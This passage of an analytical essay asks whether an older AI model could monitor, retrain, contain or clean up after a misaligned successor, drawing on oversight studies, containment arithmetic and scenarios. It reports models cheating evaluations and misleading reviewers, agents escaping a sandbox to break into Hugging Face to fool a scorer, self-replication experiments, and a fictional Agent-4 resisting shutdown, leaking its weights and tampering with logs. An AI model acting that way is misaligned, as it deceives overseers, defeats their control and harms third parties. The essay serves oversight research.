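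Zhou and colleagues found that errors were harder to detect in solutions by more capable models. On math problems where every model had made at least one error, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models belong to successive generations of one family, so the 17% is for a predecessor checking its successor. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors, while strong models were more likely to make a mistake early and reason consistently from it to a wrong answer.

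On problems of medium difficulty, checkers' accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing scores 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly rose. Checkers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution they are checking, but on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. This had happened in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem.

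GPT-4o filtered strong models' solutions only a little better than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A developer choosing between two predecessors to monitor a successor might therefore gain almost nothing from the newer one if the successor's work is beyond both. Both predecessors would be on the flat part at the bottom of the three-part curve.

### Does the monitor know what to look for?

Monitors can also fail at tasks well within their ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on protecting customers' privacy. A user asks an AI service for one of their own details, and the monitor has to decide whether the reply came from another customer's record. Because Xu generated the cases by a known rule, there is an exact limit on how well any monitor could do from a single exchange:

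balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies that it approves, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks and clean replies look, from 0 (exactly alike) to 1 (always possible to tell apart).

When TV was 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, the leaks were obvious. For example, a user who asked for a delivery address might receive a blood type. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right field scores 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

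The shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points, and Xu detected no link between a model's shortfall and its capability. With nine models, the test could detect only a strong link, so a moderate one may well exist.

Most of the shortfall disappeared when Xu added a short rule telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models tested with and without the rule rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, and capability could account for some of them.

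When a leaked value looks as plausible as the real one, an instruction is not enough, because a single exchange does not contain the answer. Xu therefore let monitors compare two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed in between:

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
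| The customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

When the monitor had the rule but only one run, it had to predict the second run and did no better than guessing. Six models took the test with the true record, and all scored 100% once they had the rule.

A model from 2024 may therefore be a good enough monitor if the developer can tell it what to check and give it something to compare against. After a rollback, staff usually know at least one thing that the successor did. In the example of the twelve database sessions, they know that it rented a server, so they can give the predecessor a list of permitted addresses and have it flag every connection to any other address. This is close to Xu's best condition. But staff cannot write such a rule for misbehaviour they have not thought of. Comparing two runs is also less reliable against a misaligned successor because, as Xu acknowledges, a system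 that knows it is being probed can behave well during the probe.

Telling the predecessor to watch for anything unusual is a poor substitute for telling it which detail to check. In another test, a second detail in the reply could also leak. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in the other. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. At that rate, the database example's 21,600 commands an hour would produce about 16,000 false alarms, and checking them would take 45 of the 60 people the monitor was supposed to replace.

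A lack of alarms would not be very reassuring either. Xu gave monitors undecidable cases and the option to say they could not verify them, but the monitors chose that option only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. Models were also too confident about the test itself. Two leading models approved all 40 kinds of case in an earlier version of the test, but a simple statistical check later revealed a bias that invalidated three of Xu's findings.

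A predecessor that does well on one fault may fail on another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. With two runs and a rule, the average was 83.9%, but individual models scored from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. Record length also affected models unevenly. As the records grew from 2 turns to 64, two of seven models lost up to 39 points while the other five held steady or improved, and their results on short records did not predict which would fail. A developer relying on a particular predecessor would have to test it first on each fault it might need to catch, and on records as long as the real ones.

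## Can intermediate models bridge a gap too wide for one step?

A predecessor too weak to oversee its successor may still be able to oversee a model of intermediate strength. Suppose the successor leads by 500 general points. The developer could train a new model 250 points above the predecessor, have the predecessor check and correct it, and then use this middle model to oversee one at the successor's level. Engels and colleagues call such a chain nested scalable oversight. After a rollback, the most natural use of the chain is to build an aligned replacement for the successor, since the developer will eventually want back the abilities it gave up.

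### Smaller steps, but more of them

Every step in the chain has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo formula. In the simplest case, Guard and Houdini ratings both rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let G be the general gap between predecessor and successor, D the gap between them at the task, and n the number of equal steps. The overseer at each step then faces a task gap of

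D − G + G/n

and the chance of overall success is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))ⁿ

The difference G − D is the overseer's head start. Splitting the climb into n steps divides the general gap by n, but the overseer gets the full head start at every step. For a general gap of 500 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Gap per step if D = 300 | Overall success | Gap per step if D = 0 | Overall success |
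|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 18% | −250 | 65% |
| 3 | −33 | 16% | −333 | 66% |
| 4 | −75 | 14% | −375 | 65% |
| 5 | −100 | 11% | −400 | 62% |

If the predecessor starts 300 points behind its successor at the task, adding one intermediate model raises the chance of success by only three percentage points, and adding a second lowers it again. If the two start level, the first intermediate model raises the chance by 15 percentage points and the second by about one more.

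The overseer's head start limits how likely a chain is to succeed. In the D = 300 case it is 200 points, so an overseer beats an equally capable model 76% of the time. Three steps, however small, can therefore never do better than 0.76³, or 44%. If the task gap is still 300 points but the general gap is 1,000, the head start is 700 points and an overseer beats an equally capable model 98% of the time. A chain of six steps then raises the chance of success to 76%, from 15% with a single step. Engels and colleagues point out the odd consequence that, for a given gap at the task, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. The reason is that a task on which the successor leads by only 300 points, despite a general lead of 1,000, must heavily favour overseers.

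Without a head start, extra steps only do harm, because no overseer in the chain has better than even odds.

With a head start of 200, a middle model helps only if the general gap is more than about 370 points, the break-even point at which the formula gives the same result for one step and two. No head start, however large, lowers that figure below about 240. Steeper slopes lower the break-even points in proportion, so if both ratings rose by three points per general point, 240 would become 80. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 34 Arena points apart. On these assumptions, a developer that goes back a version or two should have the predecessor oversee the successor directly.

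### What the four games predict

Engels and colleagues also applied the theory to the lines they had fitted to their four oversight games, using the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

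In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards improve faster with general ability than Houdinis do. The head start therefore grows as the models in the chain get stronger, and the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improve faster, so the head start shrinks. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for wider ones. The Backdoor Code result is discouraging because building a replacement involves checking a lot of code. However, the Houdinis' rapid improvement came mostly from weak models failing to write working backdoors, so the estimate may be too pessimistic for current models.

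The estimates also extend the fitted lines well beyond the data, and the calculation assumes that neither side's rating levels off.

A developer that used a chain like this for every new generation of models would repeat the risk with each one. If each chain succeeded 90% of the time, the chance of no failures would drop below half by the seventh chain.

### Two doubtful assumptions

Multiplying the chances treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. A chain of three independent steps, each with a 55% chance of success, would succeed about 17% of the time. If the same few faults defeat every overseer, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the chain's chance could be as high as 55%. But a middle model with a slight uncorrected bias might be a worse overseer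 than its rating suggests, which would lower the chance of success at the next step.

The formula also counts one failure as the end of the chain. But a developer training a replacement in a closed environment can discard the model and try again when it notices that a step has failed, so only unnoticed failures matter.

A more serious problem is that the theory assumes each overseen model becomes trustworthy. A Guard in Backdoor Code wins by spotting the backdoor, but this doesn't change the model that wrote it. In the formula, that model still becomes the Guard for the next step. In reality, somebody would have to retrain it in a way that changes how it behaves when nobody is checking. The four games involved no training. Whether a weaker model can train a stronger one is a separate empirical question, which researchers have studied since 2023.

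### Weaker models as teachers

The idea of aligning a slightly stronger model, and using it to align a stronger one still, is older than the experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

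performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the larger model's score after learning from the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student score is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the larger model has recovered half the gap.

Student models nearly always beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Developers train chatbots using models that make such predictions, called reward models, so this task was the closest to teaching a model what its developers want.

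Burns and colleagues also tried a chain on chess puzzles, with two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and each model labelling examples for the next. This clearly helped, especially with larger students. In preliminary experiments on language tasks the chain helped only slightly, and in reward modelling it didn't help at all. They explain that smaller steps are useful when students recover less of the gap as it widens, which happened only in chess. So a developer can't assume that a chain will help with alignment just because it helps with some other skill.

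Students must also have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. In a chain, each student becomes the next teacher and could pass those mistakes on. Larger students copied fewer of them, which is encouraging. But when the gap between teacher and student was wide, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they fitted the teacher's errors.

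The most effective remedy on language tasks was to reward the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With this change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The method makes sense if the student can already produce the right answer and only needs prompting to do so. It would be risky for retraining a misaligned successor, because the successor's own judgement may be what needs correcting.

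### Do smaller gaps make better lessons?

A later method, described in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), requires two versions of the teacher, one from before its alignment training and one from after. The teacher writes answers by favouring words that are much more likely under the aligned version than under the unaligned one, which exaggerates the effects of the alignment training. The student trains on these answers and then learns to prefer them to its own.

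This method raised the student's average score on two tests of instruction-following from 35.2 to 52.7, using a teacher of 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a student of 7 billion, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Training on the aligned teacher's ordinary answers left the score at 35.9, and the confidence method from Burns and colleagues lowered it to 25.3. So a weak teacher can make a strong student better or worse, depending largely on the method. To use the first method after a rollback, a developer would need to have kept the checkpoint from before the predecessor's alignment training.

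*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. But the gains may have come from the teacher's greater capability rather than the smaller gap, because the student stayed the same size and a closer teacher was also a more capable one. Each teacher had also had its own alignment training, whereas the middle model in a chain would have learned its alignment from the weak model below it. The experiment did not test whether a model aligned that way would be a good teacher. The scores also measure how well a model responds to instructions, not whether it is safe.

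### Sonnet 5 trains Opus 4.8

The closest existing test of a predecessor correcting its successor comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 until the checkpoint's alignment scores were close to those of the released model. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

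Sonnet 5 worked as an automated researcher, proposing sets of training examples, checking how the trained checkpoint scored, and trying again. It could not invent new training methods, so each attempt took few resources. The scores came from Petri, an automated audit in which one model draws the target into situations that might bring out bad behaviour, and a judge model rates what the target does. The audit covered ten known failures, and Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected attempts that made the checkpoint refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested.

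In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's original audit score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas published alignment recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. If alignment training can work with so little data, a developer could feasibly repeat it at every step of a chain.

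The capability gap was tiny, however. Chen and colleagues put Sonnet 5 at 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the checkpoint at 158. Two points is about seven weeks of progress and is within the uncertainty of Epoch's scores, so the two models may be equally capable. The 158 is also Epoch's score for the finished Opus 4.8, and an early checkpoint could be somewhat weaker. The experiment tested only one step of this size, so its result may not hold for the 5-point gap that a four-month rollback would create.

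The comparison of 65% with 72% also makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, while Anthropic's training had to produce a model for general use. Its 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to owe something to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare automated researchers with human ones. Their Petri audits used an even older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge, so a fault too subtle for that model to detect would not have lowered the score.

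### Known faults and willing pupils

Sonnet 5 had ten known failures to fix and could measure its progress on each. A developer that has just withdrawn a misaligned successor may have seen only one incident and have no test for the underlying fault. Chen and colleagues say the approach could fail here, because without a test an automated researcher has no test result to improve. They suggest building a test automatically from a few examples of a new failure. A developer with logs of the successor misbehaving could supply those examples, but Chen and colleagues have not shown that the method works.

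In another of their experiments, how well a method generalised depended on the benchmarks used to develop it. Automated researchers running on Opus 4.8 tried to protect a small model from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the material a model is reading. When they optimised for a single benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Methods developed against several benchmarks at once carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers had not seen.

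Scores can also rise for the wrong reason. In a week-long run on GLM-4-32B, an open model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on the combined safety measure, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started to refuse too many harmless requests. The best attempt they accepted scored 22. They had expected this problem and set up a check for it. A predecessor working on an unfamiliar fault may have no such check.

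The trainer may also misbehave. In the main experiments, where Opus 4.8 trained much smaller models, a monitor caught it cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often it resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from the detected cheating. However, the reviewer that confirmed each case was also Opus 4.8, so the count would miss any cheating that it tended to overlook.

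Most importantly, the checkpoint was an unfinished model with known weaknesses, and Chen and colleagues do not report that it tried to resist training. A misaligned successor, by contrast, might recognise the audit, behave well until training was over, and keep its aims. Rejecting attempts that make the model more likely to suspect it is being tested offers only limited protection, because the successor may have been able to recognise tests from the start.

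Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks. This would matter at every step of a chain if the developer corrects each model early and then trains it to full strength.

### Where the middle models come from

A chain needs models of intermediate ability. The versions released between the predecessor and the successor are the obvious candidates, but they may carry the same fault, which is usually why a rollback leaves a wide gap. Suppose Opus 5 turned out to be misaligned and the developer trusted nothing later than Opus 4.5. The gap would be 11.6 points on Epoch's index. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 would divide it into steps of 5 points or less, but the developer doesn't trust them. If it did, it would have gone back only to Opus 4.8 and faced a gap of 3.9 points.

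The theory doesn't rule out using suspect models as intermediates, since every model in the chain starts out untrusted. The predecessor could try to correct Opus 4.6 first, then use it to correct Opus 4.7, and so on. This depends entirely on each model becoming trustworthy once its overseer has tried to correct it. If Opus 4.6 kept the fault, it might let the same fault pass in the models it oversees.

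Training new intermediate models from the last trusted checkpoint avoids this problem, but only if the developer knows what caused the fault. Otherwise the new training may reproduce the fault.

Using intermediate models is also slow. Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to complete one small step with an existing checkpoint. Three consecutive steps like that would take seven and a half days, and training a large model from scratch can take weeks. A developer that has switched the successor off can wait. If the successor is still running, or a copy of it has reached a rented server, the predecessor has to act long before a stronger model is ready.

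## Could a predecessor contain a successor that is still running or has been copied?

Containment depends mainly on where the successor is running. Inside the developer's data centres, staff control the electricity, the network and every account, so the predecessor only has to help them identify what to switch off. If a copy is running on someone else's machine, searchers must first find the machine and then persuade or compel its owner to act. The company in the earlier example has both problems because twelve sessions of the successor are on its own servers and a copy is on a rented one.

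### Inside the developer's data centres

Cutting the power to a whole data centre stops every model running there, however capable, but it also stops customers' work and perhaps the predecessor. A developer will usually want to switch off only some of the machines, and for that it needs an accurate list of what the successor is running.

The predecessor can help compile the list. It can use job records to match each running job to the person who requested it, and flag any that nobody can explain. It can do the same for accounts, passwords and scheduled tasks. This mostly means comparing records, which even the weaker models in Xu's privacy tests did perfectly once they had the true record and a rule to follow.

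But the list is only as accurate as the records, and a successor that has maintained the company's software for nine days may have altered them. So staff need a second count from equipment that the successor never controlled. Suppose they estimate from the electricity meters that 1,000 processors are busy, while the job records account for only 940. Nobody has to outwit the successor to notice that 60 processors are doing unexplained work. If staff can't find out what the work is, they can cut the power to those machines alone.

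Who built the controls matters more for containment than the capability gap. If the successor wrote part of the shutdown system, the predecessor has to check a better programmer's code before anyone can rely on the system. The developer also cannot assume that the successor is still where staff put it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

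### Two stories about Agent-4

The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI, has published two fictional scenarios in which a company tries to shut down a misaligned model. They are useful because each describes a specific chain of events, so a reader can see which assumptions the outcome depends on, but neither is evidence of what would really happen.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher with aims of its own. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain discovers this, shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to an older model. It builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out a later addition that let models think in a form people cannot read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can now follow its reasoning.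 They train many more models, see which ones have bad aims, and adjust the training. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October. OpenBrain loses its lead over its Chinese rival because of the time this takes.

In this ending, the older model doesn't have to contain Agent-4, because Agent-4 stops when people switch it off. Kokotajlo now regards this as a flaw. In his comments on the sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), he admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and says it would probably find some way to resist.

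The sequel changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain's American rivals are only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists. Agent-4 starts planning before anyone decides to shut it down. It does much of OpenBrain's security work, and in early October it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. In late October the US president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running instance, but by then a copy is abroad. In November Agent-4 arranges for its weights to become public, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

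Containment fails because of the second change, specifically because Agent-4 acts early. The order to shut it down comes about three weeks too late, so no predecessor brought in after that, however capable, could have kept the weights inside the building. A much weaker model guarding the weights since September might have done more good, provided that Agent-4 did not also control what that model saw.

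The original ending has some merit. A failed early attempt to resist would give staff the proof they lack, so a cautious model might wait too long. Staff could also decide on a shutdown in secret and act before the model can react. But a shutdown on this scale takes planning and testing, and OpenBrain would have to hide both from the model that guards its network.

In the sequel, OpenBrain's own older model, Agent-3, also comes under suspicion, so the nearest thing to a trusted predecessor is Elara-3, a rival company's model that is weaker than Agent-4 but aligned. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 audit each other. Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned but cannot prove it. Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's, and human experts find the results ambiguous.

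Elara-3 later makes up much of the gap. The government gives it most of OpenBrain's computing power, and more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving it. By December the United States has narrowly regained its lead in AI, but it still cannot remove Agent-4 from the countries that host it. The United States accepts a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for some months.

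Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful possibility. The sequel's author picked the branch in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to model. The sequel also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. The two stories therefore differ in more than Agent-4's behaviour, and the sequel would probably have gone worse without those changes.

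### What each side has

The predecessor's side has resources that can make up for lower ability, but many of them work only on the developer's own premises:

| | In the developer's data centres | On other people's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Staff can take it from the successor and give it to the predecessor | The predecessor probably has far more, unless a powerful host takes the successor in |
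| Hardware | Staff can cut the power or unplug a cable | Only the owner can |
| Legal authority | The developer can close any account | Searchers need the owner's consent or a court order |
| Knowledge of the systems | The successor may have written part of them | Neither side knows most of the machines |
| Concealment | Meters give staff an independent count | Nobody has a complete list of machines to check |

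The developer can also run many copies of the predecessor, for example to examine a thousand machines at once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one fails to recognise the successor on a machine, the others probably would too.

The sequel adds two advantages for an aligned model. Its account is true, and a true story is easier to keep consistent than a false one. It can also expect people to help it, if they work out which model to believe. A misaligned model's advantages are that it can do harm wherever attack is easier than defence, and that it doesn't have to ask anyone before it acts.

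The successor gains time because it can act without asking permission. Suppose the predecessor finds a copy of the successor on a rented server. It reports this to the staff on duty, who call the firm that owns the server, and the firm wants proof before it disconnects a paying customer. The successor can keep acting until the firm decides. A more capable predecessor would not shorten this delay, but a developer could, by agreeing in advance with the large hosting firms on what proof they will accept.

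A successor's greater ability may also help it less than expected. In the Wargames experiment, more capable models were hardly better at escaping, although the game's design may explain this.

### Can models copy themselves?

Copying itself is a demanding task for an AI agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica has to include the model's weights, the application code and the software environment they run in.

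In the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, models' success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute said such attempts were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

A later experiment came closer to those conditions by making the agent break into the machine it was to copy itself to. Earlier demonstrations had given the agent access. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the research group Palisade Research tested three open-weight Qwen models. Each broke into a vulnerable server, transferred its weights and the software needed to run them, and started a working replica. The replicas could then do the same to new targets, in a chain of three hops. Palisade concludes that there is no single point at which to stop such an agent, because people have to disable every copy.

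This would be harder for a successor built by a leading developer. Unlike the Qwen models, it probably doesn't have public weights. It is also presumably much bigger than the largest of the three Qwen models, which has 122 billion parameters, so few of the world's servers could run it. The experiment used vulnerable targets, so it doesn't show how often a model would succeed against well-defended ones.

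### Copying against removal

Once copies exist outside, containment works only if searchers remove them faster than they multiply. If the number of copies would double every c days with nobody removing them, and searchers would halve it every r days with no new copying, then after t days the number of copies is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/c − t/r)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The number falls if r is smaller than c and grows if r is larger.

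Suppose there are 100 copies and the number doubles every seven days. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either one for a real escape.

| Searchers remove half every | Net effect | Starting from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Halves every 5 days | Below one after 35 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 17.5 days | Below one after 116 days |
| 6 days | Halves every 42 days | Below one after 279 days |
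| 7 days | No change | Still 100 |
| 10 days | Doubles every 23 days | About 3,100 after 116 days |

A more capable successor may copy itself faster, and a less capable predecessor may take longer to find each copy. Near the break-even point, small differences in either rate matter a great deal. If searchers slow from five days to six, the search takes more than twice as long, and if they slow to ten, they fail. So if a predecessor takes twice as long to trace a machine as its successor would, it could fail where a model as capable as the successor would succeed. But if most of the ten days is spent waiting for hosting firms to reply, a better model would barely help, though more lawyers might.

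Each week of delay also lengthens the search by two and a half weeks, because the number of copies doubles in that week and the search has a net halving time of 17.5 days.

A copy may survive even after the average number of copies falls below one. If each copy multiplies and disappears at random, independently of the others, there is about a 25% chance that at least one survives on day 116. Searchers would have to continue for about 200 days to be 99% sure that none remain. They would also need a way to tell whether the copies are gone or just well hidden, since they could find nothing in either case.

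The formula also assumes that every copy is equally easy to reach. Suppose 95 of the 100 copies are in places where searchers remove half every five days, and the other five are in a country that refuses to cooperate. If each group multiplies only within its own territory, after 70 days the 95 copies will have fallen to about six and the other five will have grown to 5,120. Improving the predecessor would not change this. The search would depend on diplomacy, as it does in the sequel, where the United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let inspectors look for Agent-4.

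In practice, a shortage of hardware would slow the growth well before then. If each copy needed eight data-centre processors, 5,120 copies would need about 41,000, and it would be hard to use that many without their owner noticing. A large successor is therefore easier to contain while it needs that much hardware, and searchers can start with the fairly small number of firms that own suitable machines. A successor that could produce a smaller version of itself would remove much of this advantage.

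### Knowing whose model it is

Searchers can look for the successor only if they know it is causing the trouble. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the research organisation RAND used to test how officials might cope without that knowledge. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

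The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Preparing to fight China while asking for its close cooperation would be very difficult.

A few measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. For a more specific response, the players wanted a quick way to capture and study copies of an AI model and determine its origin. They expected the government to need help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts, and from the owners of the affected networks, who have the information about what the agents are doing.

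A developer that has just rolled back a model could provide some of this help better than anyone else, because it has the successor's original weights and could compare a captured copy with them directly. If investigators had only records of an attack, the predecessor could compare them with the successor's past work and look for the same habits. A match would be weaker evidence, since a capable model could change its habits or imitate another's. In the sequel, inspectors identify Agent-4 by a kind of fingerprint, but the author thinks a model like Agent-4 could quite possibly defeat such a technique.

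All this requires the developer to disclose that a copy is missing. If it keeps quiet for a week to protect its reputation, a government may spend that week preparing for war with the wrong opponent.

Four runs are too few to show what a real government would do, and in one of them 11 of the 12 players were analysts. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but in the scenario, AI agents were all over the world's networks before the players could act against them. The players' pessimism is therefore weak evidence about a case with one copy on one rented server.

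### Hunters and vermin

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice once copies of an AI have spread around the world. Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, assumes that the AI threatens the survival of the government or of large numbers of people.

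Two of the measures target the infrastructure that every copy needs. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 of them. Buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has many alternative routes, and a shutdown would slow the copies' spread without removing any. It would also cut the predecessor off from the machines it was searching.

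The third measure is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds, both hypothetical.

"Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their processing power on useless calculations. This would lengthen c in the formula by leaving fewer machines for new copies. The vermin would not have to understand the rogue AI, but they would have to break into computers and keep altering themselves to survive there. A sufficiently capable rogue AI might adapt faster and wipe them out. If they succeeded, people would be left with self-altering programs in the world's computers. An off switch could shut them down, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than recovering afterwards.

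A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them, which would shorten r. It would have to get into the same systems as the rogue AI, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because a hunter that has to respect limits may lose to an opponent without them. The hunter's large advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to gather what it could from machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits if ability does depend on computing power.

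He finds AI tools more promising than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. His analysis leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, which he says would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. The drastic measures are for cases where the search has already failed.

A predecessor would be an awkward choice for hunting down a rogue successor. Vermeer has in mind narrow tools with little or no independence, whereas a predecessor is a general-purpose model. Its developer has probably trained it to refuse to break into other people's computers, and would have to undo that training and then teach it to attack. The main reason to trust the predecessor is its record in ordinary use, which would be very weak evidence of how it would behave after this retraining. If the retrained version got out of control, staff would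 have two rogue models to find.

The predecessor might be more useful as the hunter's supervisor. Vermeer suggests pairing a hunter with a guardrail AI like those Engels and colleagues studied, but warns that guardrails could slow the hunter too much for it to win. A predecessor could do this job without training in attack. It would approve or block each deletion, check that the target was a copy of the successor, and shut the hunter down if it went beyond its task. But a hunter good enough to catch the successor would probably also be more capable than the predecessor, at least at breaking into computers, so the developer would again rely on a weaker model to oversee a stronger one.

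## Could a predecessor find and undo what its successor did?

Stopping a successor and all its copies does not undo the changes it made. The closest thing to a real test of whether a weaker model could find and undo such changes came in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated with a model that was probably several months behind the ones that had attacked it.

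### The break-in and the investigation

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and on a research model for internal use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them got out of their sandbox through a flaw in the internal store that supplied them with software packages. They then got into Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, using other people's login details they had found on the internet and weaknesses in the company's systems.

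Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents who joined the attack mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The three, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

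An AI system that sorts security alerts at Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Several other tools had picked up signs of it, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The team cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When the company disclosed the attack three days later, it still didn't know whose model was responsible.

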